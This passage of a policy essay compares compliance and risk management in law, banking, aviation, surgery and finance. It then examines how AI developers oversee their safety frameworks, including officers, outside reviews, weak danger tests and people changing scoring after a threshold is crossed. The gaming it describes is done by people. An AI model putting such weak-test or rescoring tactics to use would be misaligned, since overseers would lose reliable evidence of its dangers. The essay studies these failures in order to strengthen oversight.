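The law gives directors a personal reason to care more about compliance than about risk. Many large US companies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's main businesses, are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply different standards to compliance failures and risk management failures.

The Caremark case of 1996 concerned a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. The court said that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as never trying to set up a system for reporting violations to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in a suit against the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because AmSouth had a reasonable reporting system, even though its employees had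 failed to use it properly.

Citigroup shareholders tried to extend the idea to business risk, arguing that the directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, on which the bank lost billions. In 2009 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, dismissed those claims. It distinguished between failing to watch for illegal conduct and failing to see how large a business risk was. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally do not second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, even if it turns out terribly.

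*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the compliance duty more demanding. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure for managers to report problems to it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because routine compliance by managers did not show that the directors had tried to monitor the company's most important safety risk.

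A director of an AI developer who never asks whether the company obeys safety laws is therefore more exposed to liability than one who votes to release a lawful model after hearing that it has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The first director can reduce that exposure with a committee, a reporting procedure and good minutes. Under *Marchand*, a bare checklist is a poor defence, but directors will still want records showing that they paid attention, and a committee can produce those without much thought.

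The courts have a good reason for the difference. If every failed gamble led to a lawsuit, directors would turn down risks that their shareholders want them to take. That reasoning is less convincing when most of the possible harm falls on people who aren't shareholders. Still, the cases are evidence only of the legal risks directors face, so they don't tell us how directors spend their time.

### Too many warnings

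Banks offer better evidence about behaviour, because they have to report suspicious customers to the government. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers split their deposits to stay under the limit, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything that looks wrong. The government left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not plan around it and banks would have to use their judgment.

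*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a government that fines banks for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting an innocent transaction. The bank sees an imperfect signal about each transaction and cannot pass on everything it knows in a short report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and decides whether to investigate on that basis.

An example with invented numbers shows how a high fine destroys information. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. Of the 10,800 transactions the signal marks as suspicious, 900 (8.3 percent) are laundering. Of the other 89,200, only 100 (about 0.11 percent) are.

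Suppose also that each report costs the bank $50, and that the government discovers one in ten of the laundering cases the bank doesn't report. The bank will report a transaction if the chance of laundering, times 0.1, times the fine, is more than $50. If the fine is at least $6,000 per missed case, the bank will report the suspicious group. If the fine is above roughly $446,000, it will report everything. The government then receives 100,000 reports and knows only that 1 percent of them concern laundering, which it would have known without any reports.

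Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a small fee for each report, because each unnecessary report makes the others less useful. In the model, fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more serious crimes harder, which already raises the bank's risk of getting caught.

US filings rose, as Takáts predicted. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, counted roughly 60,000 from banks and other deposit-takers in 1996 and 380,000 in 2004. In fiscal 2023, financial firms of all kinds filed about 4.6 million. Takáts found that fines and filings had risen while money-laundering prosecutions fell, and that regulators complained of "defensive filing". But prosecutors' priorities changed after the September 2001 attacks, so the drop in prosecutions doesn't prove that the reports had become less informative.

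Italian data suggest the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in banks' filings around on-site inspections. It found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure may have helped in Italy because an inspector can read a bank's files and ask why it reported one customer and not another, whereas a fine for missed cases rewards only volume. The study does not test this explanation.

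The filing rule requires judgment but can still lead to defensive work. The same could happen inside a developer that punishes testers for missed dangers but not for false alarms. Testers who flag all 12 of the year's launches as possibly dangerous can't be accused of missing one, but their reports don't help the board decide which launch to delay.

### The cost of a minimum requirement

A rule may also make people less willing to do more than it demands. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with pairs of people in a laboratory. One person, the agent, had 120 points and could give some up to benefit the other, the principal, who received two points for each point given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the decision open.

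Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of about 23 points if the principal did not impose it and about 17.5 if the principal did. Most of those who gave less took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Whether control benefited the principal depended on the size of the minimum, because a high minimum can make up for lost goodwill.

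In the biology case, a rule that requires three attempts per task would keep a lazy tester from making only one. It might also lead a conscientious tester, who would have made ten, to stop at three. Which effect is larger depends on how many testers of each kind the developer has.

The experiment is only a rough guide, because agents gave up their own money to a stranger and had no professional standards to uphold. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) also describe mixed results from laboratories in different countries on whether the hidden costs of control outweigh its benefits, and suggest that institutions may affect how people react. A tester who helped write the three-attempt rule would have less reason to take it as an insult.

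### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser.

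Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave concluded that it "missed the key dangers", and that careful work would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. When BAE Systems handed over the work, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards in its log open and another 30 percent unclassified.

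The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Drawing up its safety case therefore became what Haddon-Cave called a "tick-box" exercise (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

This is strong evidence of false reassurance, but weaker evidence that paperwork displaced thinking. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as diverting resources from the management of airworthiness, which would be crowding out. But if the engineers already believed the aircraft was safe, they might not have looked for fire risks even without a safety case to write. In a speech that Judiciary UK published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts and a large reorganisation at the ministry. And safety cases that prevent a fire do not lead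 to a public inquiry, so a single disaster is little evidence of how often safety cases fail.

### Safety work that does not make work safer

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, tried to explain why such work persists. They distinguish safety work, the activities a company carries out in the name of safety, from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance that may or may not prevent injuries.

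"Safety Work versus the Safety of Work" distinguishes four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that the company cares about safety, as when a manager opens a meeting with a safety message. Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the company is safe. Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them, and physical safety work changes the conditions in which people work. At an AI developer, publishing a safety report is mostly demonstrated safety work, while building a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen is physical safety work.

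In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed how safety professionals spend their days. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and found physical changes difficult to make for organisational reasons. Many could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' goals took priority over the professionals' advice.

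Evidence that safety staff do a lot of paperwork does not show what they would do without it. Staff whom managers ignore may fill in forms because the forms are the only part of the job they control. In that case the paperwork is a symptom of weak authority, and abolishing it would leave them with nothing to do. Some demonstrated safety work is also worth the effort, since outsiders cannot check a developer that refuses to show them anything.

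### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have tested a checklist on far more cases than any AI developer could. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on a trial of the World Health Organization's 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. The team reads the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are routine, such as counting sponges. For others, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses introduce themselves and raise any concerns about the patient.

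One study compared 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist with 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and major complications from 11 to 7 percent. These results persuaded health authorities in many countries to adopt the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

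A third comparison comes from South Carolina, which invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary programme. Fourteen completed it, and Mathias (2017) gives the results. According to the Harvard Gazette, the programme had 12 steps, including adapting the list to the hospital, testing it on a small scale and coaching teams while they used it.

| Place | How hospitals introduced the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after |
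|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | A local leader, feedback on the hospital's weaknesses, training and visits from the researchers | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Public reporting of use; no required team training | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, 14 hospitals that finished the programme | Voluntary 12-step programme with coaching | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina, the other 44 hospitals | Outside the programme or did not finish it | 3.50% | 3.71% |

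The death rates are not comparable between places because the studies covered different operations. Ontario's figures are for all surgery, and three in five of the patients there went home the same day.

Ontario's hospitals reported using a surgical checklist in at least 98 percent of operations, but Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, did not believe them. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, Leape wrote that "gaming is universal" and that the checklist probably failed to make surgery safer because teams had not really used it. About nine in ten of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had used a standard version unchanged, which Leape took as a sign that they had done little to build teams around it.

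Interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists support this. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, found that staff often recorded the surgical safety checklist as complete when it was not. One motive was to avoid blame. An Ontario surgeon explained that nurses were inclined to mark it complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another surgeon said that the extra documentation had taken time away from patients, but others thought the checklist had improved teamwork and reduced the mislabelling of specimens. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited took part, so the interviews show that these things happened but don't measure how often.

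In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues instead complained that critics blamed Ontario's hospitals and hardly considered that the checklist might not work. Earlier research had suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, so the claim that a checklist halved them was suspect. Staff also tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only operations with a completed list will make the list look more effective than it is.

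Both sides have a point. All but four of the Ontario hospitals had used some kind of educational programme or special intervention, so a lack of training does not fully explain the result there. The margin of error in Ontario runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out anything like the halving in the first study. The South Carolina hospitals that finished 12 steps were probably better organised than those that did not, and might have improved anyway. A large Scottish study summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* found a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths, but Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so it is hard to say how much the checklist contributed.

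In the first study, complications fell at two hospitals where teams did not become more likely to perform the six basic safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked. One hospital performed all six in 94 percent of operations both before and after it adopted the list, and its complications fell from 11.6 to 7 percent. At the other, the share of operations with all six steps slipped from 67 to 64 percent, and complications fell from 7.5 to 5.5 percent. The conversation may have helped more than the steps did, or something unrelated to the list may have improved. The researchers could not measure how well the teams talked to each other.

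None of these studies found that a checklist made teams think less about danger. In Ontario, the rule seems to have changed the records more than the work, and deaths did not rise. In the more successful programmes, the rule made people stop and talk, so following it partly meant exercising judgment.

An AI developer could write its compliance rules so that they also produce information a risk manager can use. In the biology case, the risk manager would have learned nothing from a box labelled "test complete". If the policy had instead required someone at the launch meeting to ask each tester aloud how a determined attacker might get a higher score, the two uneasy testers would probably have mentioned search tools and repeated attempts. A compliance officer could still have checked that someone asked the question.

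### The London Whale

Risk managers can miss dangers even when compliance work isn't the cause. In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion in its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders had built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the person behind them the London Whale. The losses embarrassed Kaplan and Mikes, who had just praised the bank's risk management.

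The main account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The JPMorgan unit that made the trades had many limits and breached them 330 times between January and the end of April 2012, according to Common Dreams (2013). By 17 April, it had exceeded one limit by 1,074 percent for 71 days, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which draws on the Senate findings. The unit had no limit on the concentration of its positions, although concentration was a large part of the danger.

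Staff responded to the breaches by changing the measurements. When the trades exceeded what the risk model allowed, they pushed for a new model, as The Hill reported in *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*. They also valued the positions more favourably. A March spreadsheet showed losses of $161 million for the year under the new valuation method, while the old one would have shown $593 million. In February, one risk measure had projected a loss of $6.3 billion, almost exactly what the bank later lost. A key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*.

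The risk staff had turned a question about danger into a question about whether a number was above the limit. Once that is the main concern, a new way to calculate the number looks like a solution. Power criticised this kind of risk management, which can happen even when the numbers are the risk department's own.

Advocates of fixed rules can draw the opposite conclusion, that JPMorgan needed stricter compliance with its risk limits. The bank received 330 warnings that it had breached them, and an officer with the power to stop trading after the first few would have prevented most of the loss. In this view, managers used judgment to explain the breaches away. I think this is right about the limits the bank had, but it had none on concentration, and stricter compliance would not have helped there because somebody had to think of that limit first.

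An AI developer could make the same mistake if a model scored 63 on a test with a threshold of 60 and the team changed the scoring because it seemed too harsh. The team might be right, since tests go out of date. The developer could require the team to report the score under both methods until someone outside the team approves the change. A JPMorgan report showing $161 million and $593 million side by side would have been hard to overlook.

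### How a developer could measure crowding out

A developer can begin by asking testers and control staff at random moments what they are doing and which decision the result might change. Suppose 25 people answer four times a week for five weeks before a new reporting rule and five weeks after it, giving 500 answers for each period. If the share of time spent analysing danger falls from 50 to 40 percent, the drop is too large to attribute to sampling error, provided the answers are roughly independent.

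The drop might still have another cause, such as a quiet month with no launches. Urbach and colleagues recommend testing hospital safety measures with randomised designs, including one in which groups start at different times. A developer could likewise introduce the rule to its teams in random order and compare teams already under the rule with those still waiting for it.

Completion rates are not very informative. Periop Leader summarises a study of 591 operations that measured how often teams completed checklist items and how often they did so purposefully. Completion was about 96 percent both in operations with delays and in those without. Purposeful completion was 77.1 percent in the delayed operations and 80.5 percent in the others. The difference is small and may not be causal, but it does not appear in the completion rates. A developer could do the equivalent by having an expert read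 a sample of test reports and judge whether the testers really tried to make the model fail.

The developer should also sort its findings by subject. Suppose the control staff reported 40 findings a quarter before the new rule, 12 of them about a dangerous ability or a weak test, and now report 90, with only 6 about those subjects. The higher total would make the staff seem more productive, but they would be finding more missing signatures and half as many safety problems. To rule out the possibility that the models have simply become safer, the developer can plant flaws that break no rule and check whether the staff find them. One such flaw is a test that follows the policy but uses prompts too weak to show what the model can do.

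The developer could test for false reassurance with a different experiment. It would give senior managers the same description of a model test and ask each to estimate the probability that the model is dangerous. A randomly chosen half would also receive a compliance report that found no breach. If the description already makes clear that the team followed the procedure, the report adds no information about the danger, and the two groups should give similar estimates. If managers with the report give lower estimates, the developer could add a sentence at the top of the report stating what the compliance staff did not check, then repeat the experiment with new cases.

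## Overseeing a safety framework: checking adherence or judging adequacy

Listing what compliance staff did not check is useful only if someone else checks those things. At AI companies with safety frameworks, this responsibility usually falls to a few senior people who also oversee the framework. Some of their duties concern adherence (whether the company did what it promised) and others concern adequacy (whether keeping those promises makes the risk acceptably low).

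### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post for about a year, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024. Under the current version of the policy, the officer has six duties: proposing changes to the policy, approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy, overseeing how the company carries it out, handling reports of possible non-compliance, and making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

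The approvals are based on the Risk Reports. Anthropic's experts draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the officer and the chief executive, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism, so they can see which objections the executives overruled. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway.

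Anthropic has stricter procedures for complaints. The May 2025 version of its policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the officer. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document its findings and correct any breach it confirms. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, and must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Employees can also ask informally whether something might violate the policy, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

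A director will therefore hear about even a doubtful complaint within about three months. But ordinarily, only the chief executive has to agree with the officer that a risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI gives similar work to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, the group and the head of safety oversee the framework's "effective design, implementation, and adherence." The group approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, assesses how capable each model is, and judges whether the safeguards leave too much risk. It can ask for deeper tests and independent experts' opinions. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can overrule them.

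OpenAI promises to investigate violations that employees report, but its framework sets no timetable for telling the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management and delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

It is harder to tell who does this work at Google DeepMind. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, but does not name that function. It is probably the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) reports approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board.

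Google DeepMind distinguishes adherence from adequacy more clearly than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its yearly review has to assess both whether the framework is appropriate for the risks and whether the company followed it. OpenAI promises a yearly review of whether its framework is still sufficient, while Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

| Company | Duty | Who has it | What it concerns |
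|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approve development and deployment | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Adequacy |
| Anthropic | Check major contracts against the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Adherence |
| Anthropic | Oversee implementation and resources | Responsible Scaling Officer | Mostly adherence |
| Anthropic | Handle reports of non-compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer or another recipient | Adherence |
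| Anthropic | Interpret the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Both |
| Anthropic | Propose changes to the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive; the board approves | Adequacy |
| OpenAI | Oversee design, implementation and adherence | Safety Advisory Group and head of safety | Both |
| OpenAI | Assess capabilities and remaining risk | Safety Advisory Group | Adequacy |
| OpenAI | Decide whether the framework covers a model | Safety Advisory Group | Adherence |
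| OpenAI | Recommend changes to the framework | Safety Advisory Group | Adequacy |
| OpenAI | Delay a release | Safety and Security Committee | Mostly adequacy |
| Google DeepMind | Accept the remaining risk before release | Unnamed governance function | Adequacy |
| Google DeepMind | Review the framework every year | Unnamed; corporate governance bodies see the result | Both |

Interpreting the policy concerns both because whoever decides what a vague requirement means also decides how much protection it gives.

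### What Anthropic's lapses meant for risk

In October 2024, Anthropic published four cases in which it had not met the full letter of its policy during the policy's first year. It judged that all four posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. The cases show that the seriousness of a breach can have little to do with the danger it poses.

The clearest breach was a round of tests that finished three days late. If the effective computing power behind the best models grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it grows by less than 2 percent in three days.

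In the second case, the policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own. The team replaced them with tasks it considered a better measure, without first updating the policy. This was a breach on one reading of an ambiguous clause, but it probably left Anthropic better informed.

The third lapse, the missing test techniques, matters more because a low score on a weak test is poor evidence of safety. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models, and had disclosed the gap in its internal report.

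The fourth concerned a safety margin. Tests were supposed to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective computing power before a model became dangerous, but in one subject area Anthropic had not designed them to establish this. It said that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, so it used rough estimates. If effective computing power grew ninefold a year, a sixfold margin would last almost ten months, but a twofold margin would last less than four, which is shorter than the new six-month interval between tests.

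After three of these lapses, Anthropic changed the rule. It extended the interval, removed the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. In response to the missing techniques, it changed its behaviour and began to track such gaps systematically. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that rewrites every rule it breaks can eventually adhere to its whole framework without changing its behaviour. A published list of lapses is therefore more useful if it states whether the company changed the rule or its behaviour after each one.

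Anthropic also judged for itself how much the lapses mattered. An outsider could have confirmed the three days by checking dates, but would have had to rerun the tests to confirm that the missing techniques made little difference.

### Hiring an outsider to check adherence

In their 2025 paper, Homewood and colleagues propose that companies voluntarily hire an independent third party to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. Only the people who carry out a framework really know whether the company follows it, and directors and employees in other departments know little more than the public. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews.

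No type of firm has all the skills for the job. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Firms that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, understand frontier AI but had never carried out a compliance review. Consultants know risk management but rarely do compliance reviews, and small AI audit firms usually have weak security. Security auditors can protect sensitive material but seldom look at how a company makes decisions. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can protect their findings, though it could also help a company keep them from the public. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour a team of firms, such as an accounting firm with a testing firm as subcontractor.

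What the reviewers can find depends on what they see. Suppose the framework in the biology case requires search tools and repeated attempts, and the team skipped both. Homewood and colleagues sort information into four tiers:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show that the company has a testing team and a rule.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, would show a signed result of 41.
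- Operational sources, such as staff interviews and meetings, might lead the reviewers to the two uneasy testers.
- Technical sources, such as system logs, would show one attempt per task and no searches.

The reviewers also need a way to rate what they find. The easiest is to grade each commitment in the framework directly, as a pass or a fail or on a scale. This works badly for vague commitments. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which is worded so loosely that Anthropic could hardly break it.

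Alternatively, the company can translate each commitment into controls, which are specific steps that reviewers can confirm. The paper's example controls for keeping a safety argument accurate after release include two named monitors and a meeting after each release. Reviewers then test a random selection of controls. If a company has 60 controls and has neglected six, a sample of 15 will catch at least one of the six about 84 percent of the time. If it has neglected only one, the chance is 25 percent, even if that one is the test for biological weapons. Because random sampling will usually expose a careless company but often miss a single dangerous gap, reviewers should always test the most important controls.

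The third method rates the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. For example, a company at the lowest level makes few or no forecasts of dangerous capabilities, while one at the third level makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. The third level is often the target. Homewood and colleagues think this method is probably too demanding for a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when it needs only one.

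#### Benefits, costs and first steps

The main benefit of reviews would be better adherence to the framework. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviews could also reassure rivals. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, so reliable evidence that competitors keep their promises would give it less reason to do so.

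However, reviewers could leak secrets, and their work takes money and staff time. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but this is weak evidence of how often reviewers are to blame. Reviewers may be lenient to keep a large client. Employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or will profit from the launch. Staff may also behave well only around scheduled reviews.

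Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition and think leading companies could achieve the first two in their first review. For comparison, the last column shows the annual review that Anthropic promises in its current policy.

| Aspect | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and testing firm | Accounting firm and several specialists | A third party |
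| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers | Not specified |
| Method | Grade the framework directly | A few controls | Detailed controls | Check the main procedural commitments |
| Publication | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report | Not promised |
| Response to a breach | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until more key areas comply | Not specified |
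| Timing | When convenient | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | About every 12 months |

The minimalist review would probably miss the breach in the biology case. It could still be a useful rehearsal, but the company could announce the review, and customers might take that as a sign of safety. The second level is a much better place to start because its interviews might include the testers.

Anthropic commits to a regular schedule of reviews, but its policy does not oblige it to publish the results, so outsiders may never learn about a bad one. Even a good result would have limited significance, because the review will examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

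### Outside reviews of adequacy

Anthropic has a separate process for outside experts to judge its Risk Reports. They assess whether a report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and what would reduce the risk further. They also judge whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They publish their findings, and Anthropic can restrict only the disclosure of confidential information.

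The weakness is that outside review comes late. The officer and the chief executive approve a report before it goes to the board. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, by which time Anthropic may already have acted on the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this, but the two executives would still have decided first.

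Other experts have judged the frameworks uninvited. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reviewed the February 2026 rewrite. They disliked it at first, mainly because Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. They also thought it better for Anthropic to admit constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow in practice. But they objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions, so it "will effectively be grading its own homework".

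A compliance review could not have produced any of these conclusions, because Anthropic could have followed both the old and the new policy. The change of mind is also typical of adequacy reviews, because Williams and Freund had to compare the new policy with what Anthropic would otherwise have done, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

A similar review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approved of the company's new lower danger thresholds and tighter security. It called the new governance section thin and criticised the reliance on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

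Both reviews examined a framework as a document. Homewood and colleagues also include how a company implements its framework in their definition of adequacy, and assessing that requires inside access. Outside bodies including METR and the UK AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's models. Their results are evidence about the models, but a company could give testers a good model and still have a framework that would allow a bad one to be released.

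### The author as judge

Suppose the developer in the biology case has an officer with the same powers as Anthropic's, and the policy requires "realistic" tests. A tester complains that plain prompts are not realistic. The officer, who helped write the policy, rules that they are, closes the complaint, approves the release and proposes clearer wording for the next version. Each step is within the officer's authority. The officer may be honest, since people who write a rule remember what they meant and tend to read that meaning into the words. If they overlooked a danger when they wrote the policy, they are also likely to overlook it in a report.

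At Anthropic, the people who write, apply and oversee the policy have close personal and professional ties. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the February 2026 version, according to Williams and Freund. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI*, wrote that Karnofsky joined to work on the policy, reported to Kaplan, and had once shared a home with Dario Amodei. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Anthropic would reject an outside reviewer with such relationships, but its policy sets no similar condition for the insiders who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. These relationships don't show that anyone has misjudged a risk.

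OpenAI combined similar tasks in the head of preparedness job it advertised in December 2025. The job included developing accounts of possible harm, running tests of capabilities and setting risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The same person would have helped to set the thresholds and to test whether a model crossed them.

Involving the person who wrote a threshold is useful because they know which danger it was meant to catch, and can object when a model stays below it but is dangerous anyway. Banks accept a similar overlap in their risk managers' work because internal auditors later examine that work.

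Besides checking signatures, an independent officer without technical training can ask whether the report answers every objection colleagues raised, and whether anyone changed an assumption after seeing the result. But the officer would probably not know that search tools can raise a model's score by 20 points, and might accept a confident assurance that they make no difference.

### Separating the roles

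The easiest remedy is to split the officer's duties. The policy's writer could keep approving tests and proposing changes, while someone who did not write it, such as the chief compliance officer, interprets it and handles complaints. The writer could still explain a rule's purpose, preferably in notes written before any dispute. This would make findings about adherence more credible but do little for findings about adequacy, because the writer would still decide whether a risk is acceptable.

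Outside experts can help judge whether a framework is adequate, but there are few of them, and many already work with the companies. Homewood and colleagues recommend adding a testing firm to the review team, but also avoiding reviewers who sell the company other services, such as model evaluations. Following both recommendations would rule out many of the firms that know a company's models best. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving the Trust a veto over its choice of reviewers. Developers could go further and pay into a common fund that assigns the reviewers, so no firm depends on pleasing the company it reviews.

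A board committee can be both independent and knowledgeable if the company chooses its members well. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a professor of machine learning, not an OpenAI executive. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a promise when they allowed it that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. A director who keeps that promise cannot treat lost revenue as a reason to oppose a delay. Still, Kolter's committee mostly sees what OpenAI's staff prepare for it, though with its own budget it could pay someone to repeat a test.

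Companies could check whether these remedies work. To test the split, they could give the policy's author and the independent officer the same 20 old complaints, with names removed. If the author finds two breaches and the officer finds nine, a technical panel could examine the seven on which they differ. If the panel sided with the author on most of them, that would suggest the officer lacks the knowledge for the job.

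A company could test outside experts by giving the same Risk Report to two teams that do not communicate. Suppose each team marks 30 percent of the report's claims as unsupported. Even if both teams chose at random, they would agree on about 58 percent of the claims. Agreement near that figure would mean that the verdict depends on which team the company hired. Agreement on 90 percent would suggest that both teams are responding to something in the report, though they could still share a mistake.

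A committee with its own budget could order the main danger tests repeated for one launch in four, chosen at random after staff submit their results. If the repeat scores are regularly ten points higher, the committee has been relying on weak tests. Staff would also have a reason to try harder the first time, knowing that any launch might be chosen.

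## What happens when the law binds a company to its own safety rules

A developer that adopts outside reviews or random repeat tests can drop them when they become inconvenient. California made that riskier with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

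### What SB 53 requires

The act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers companies that train a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must have a safety framework.

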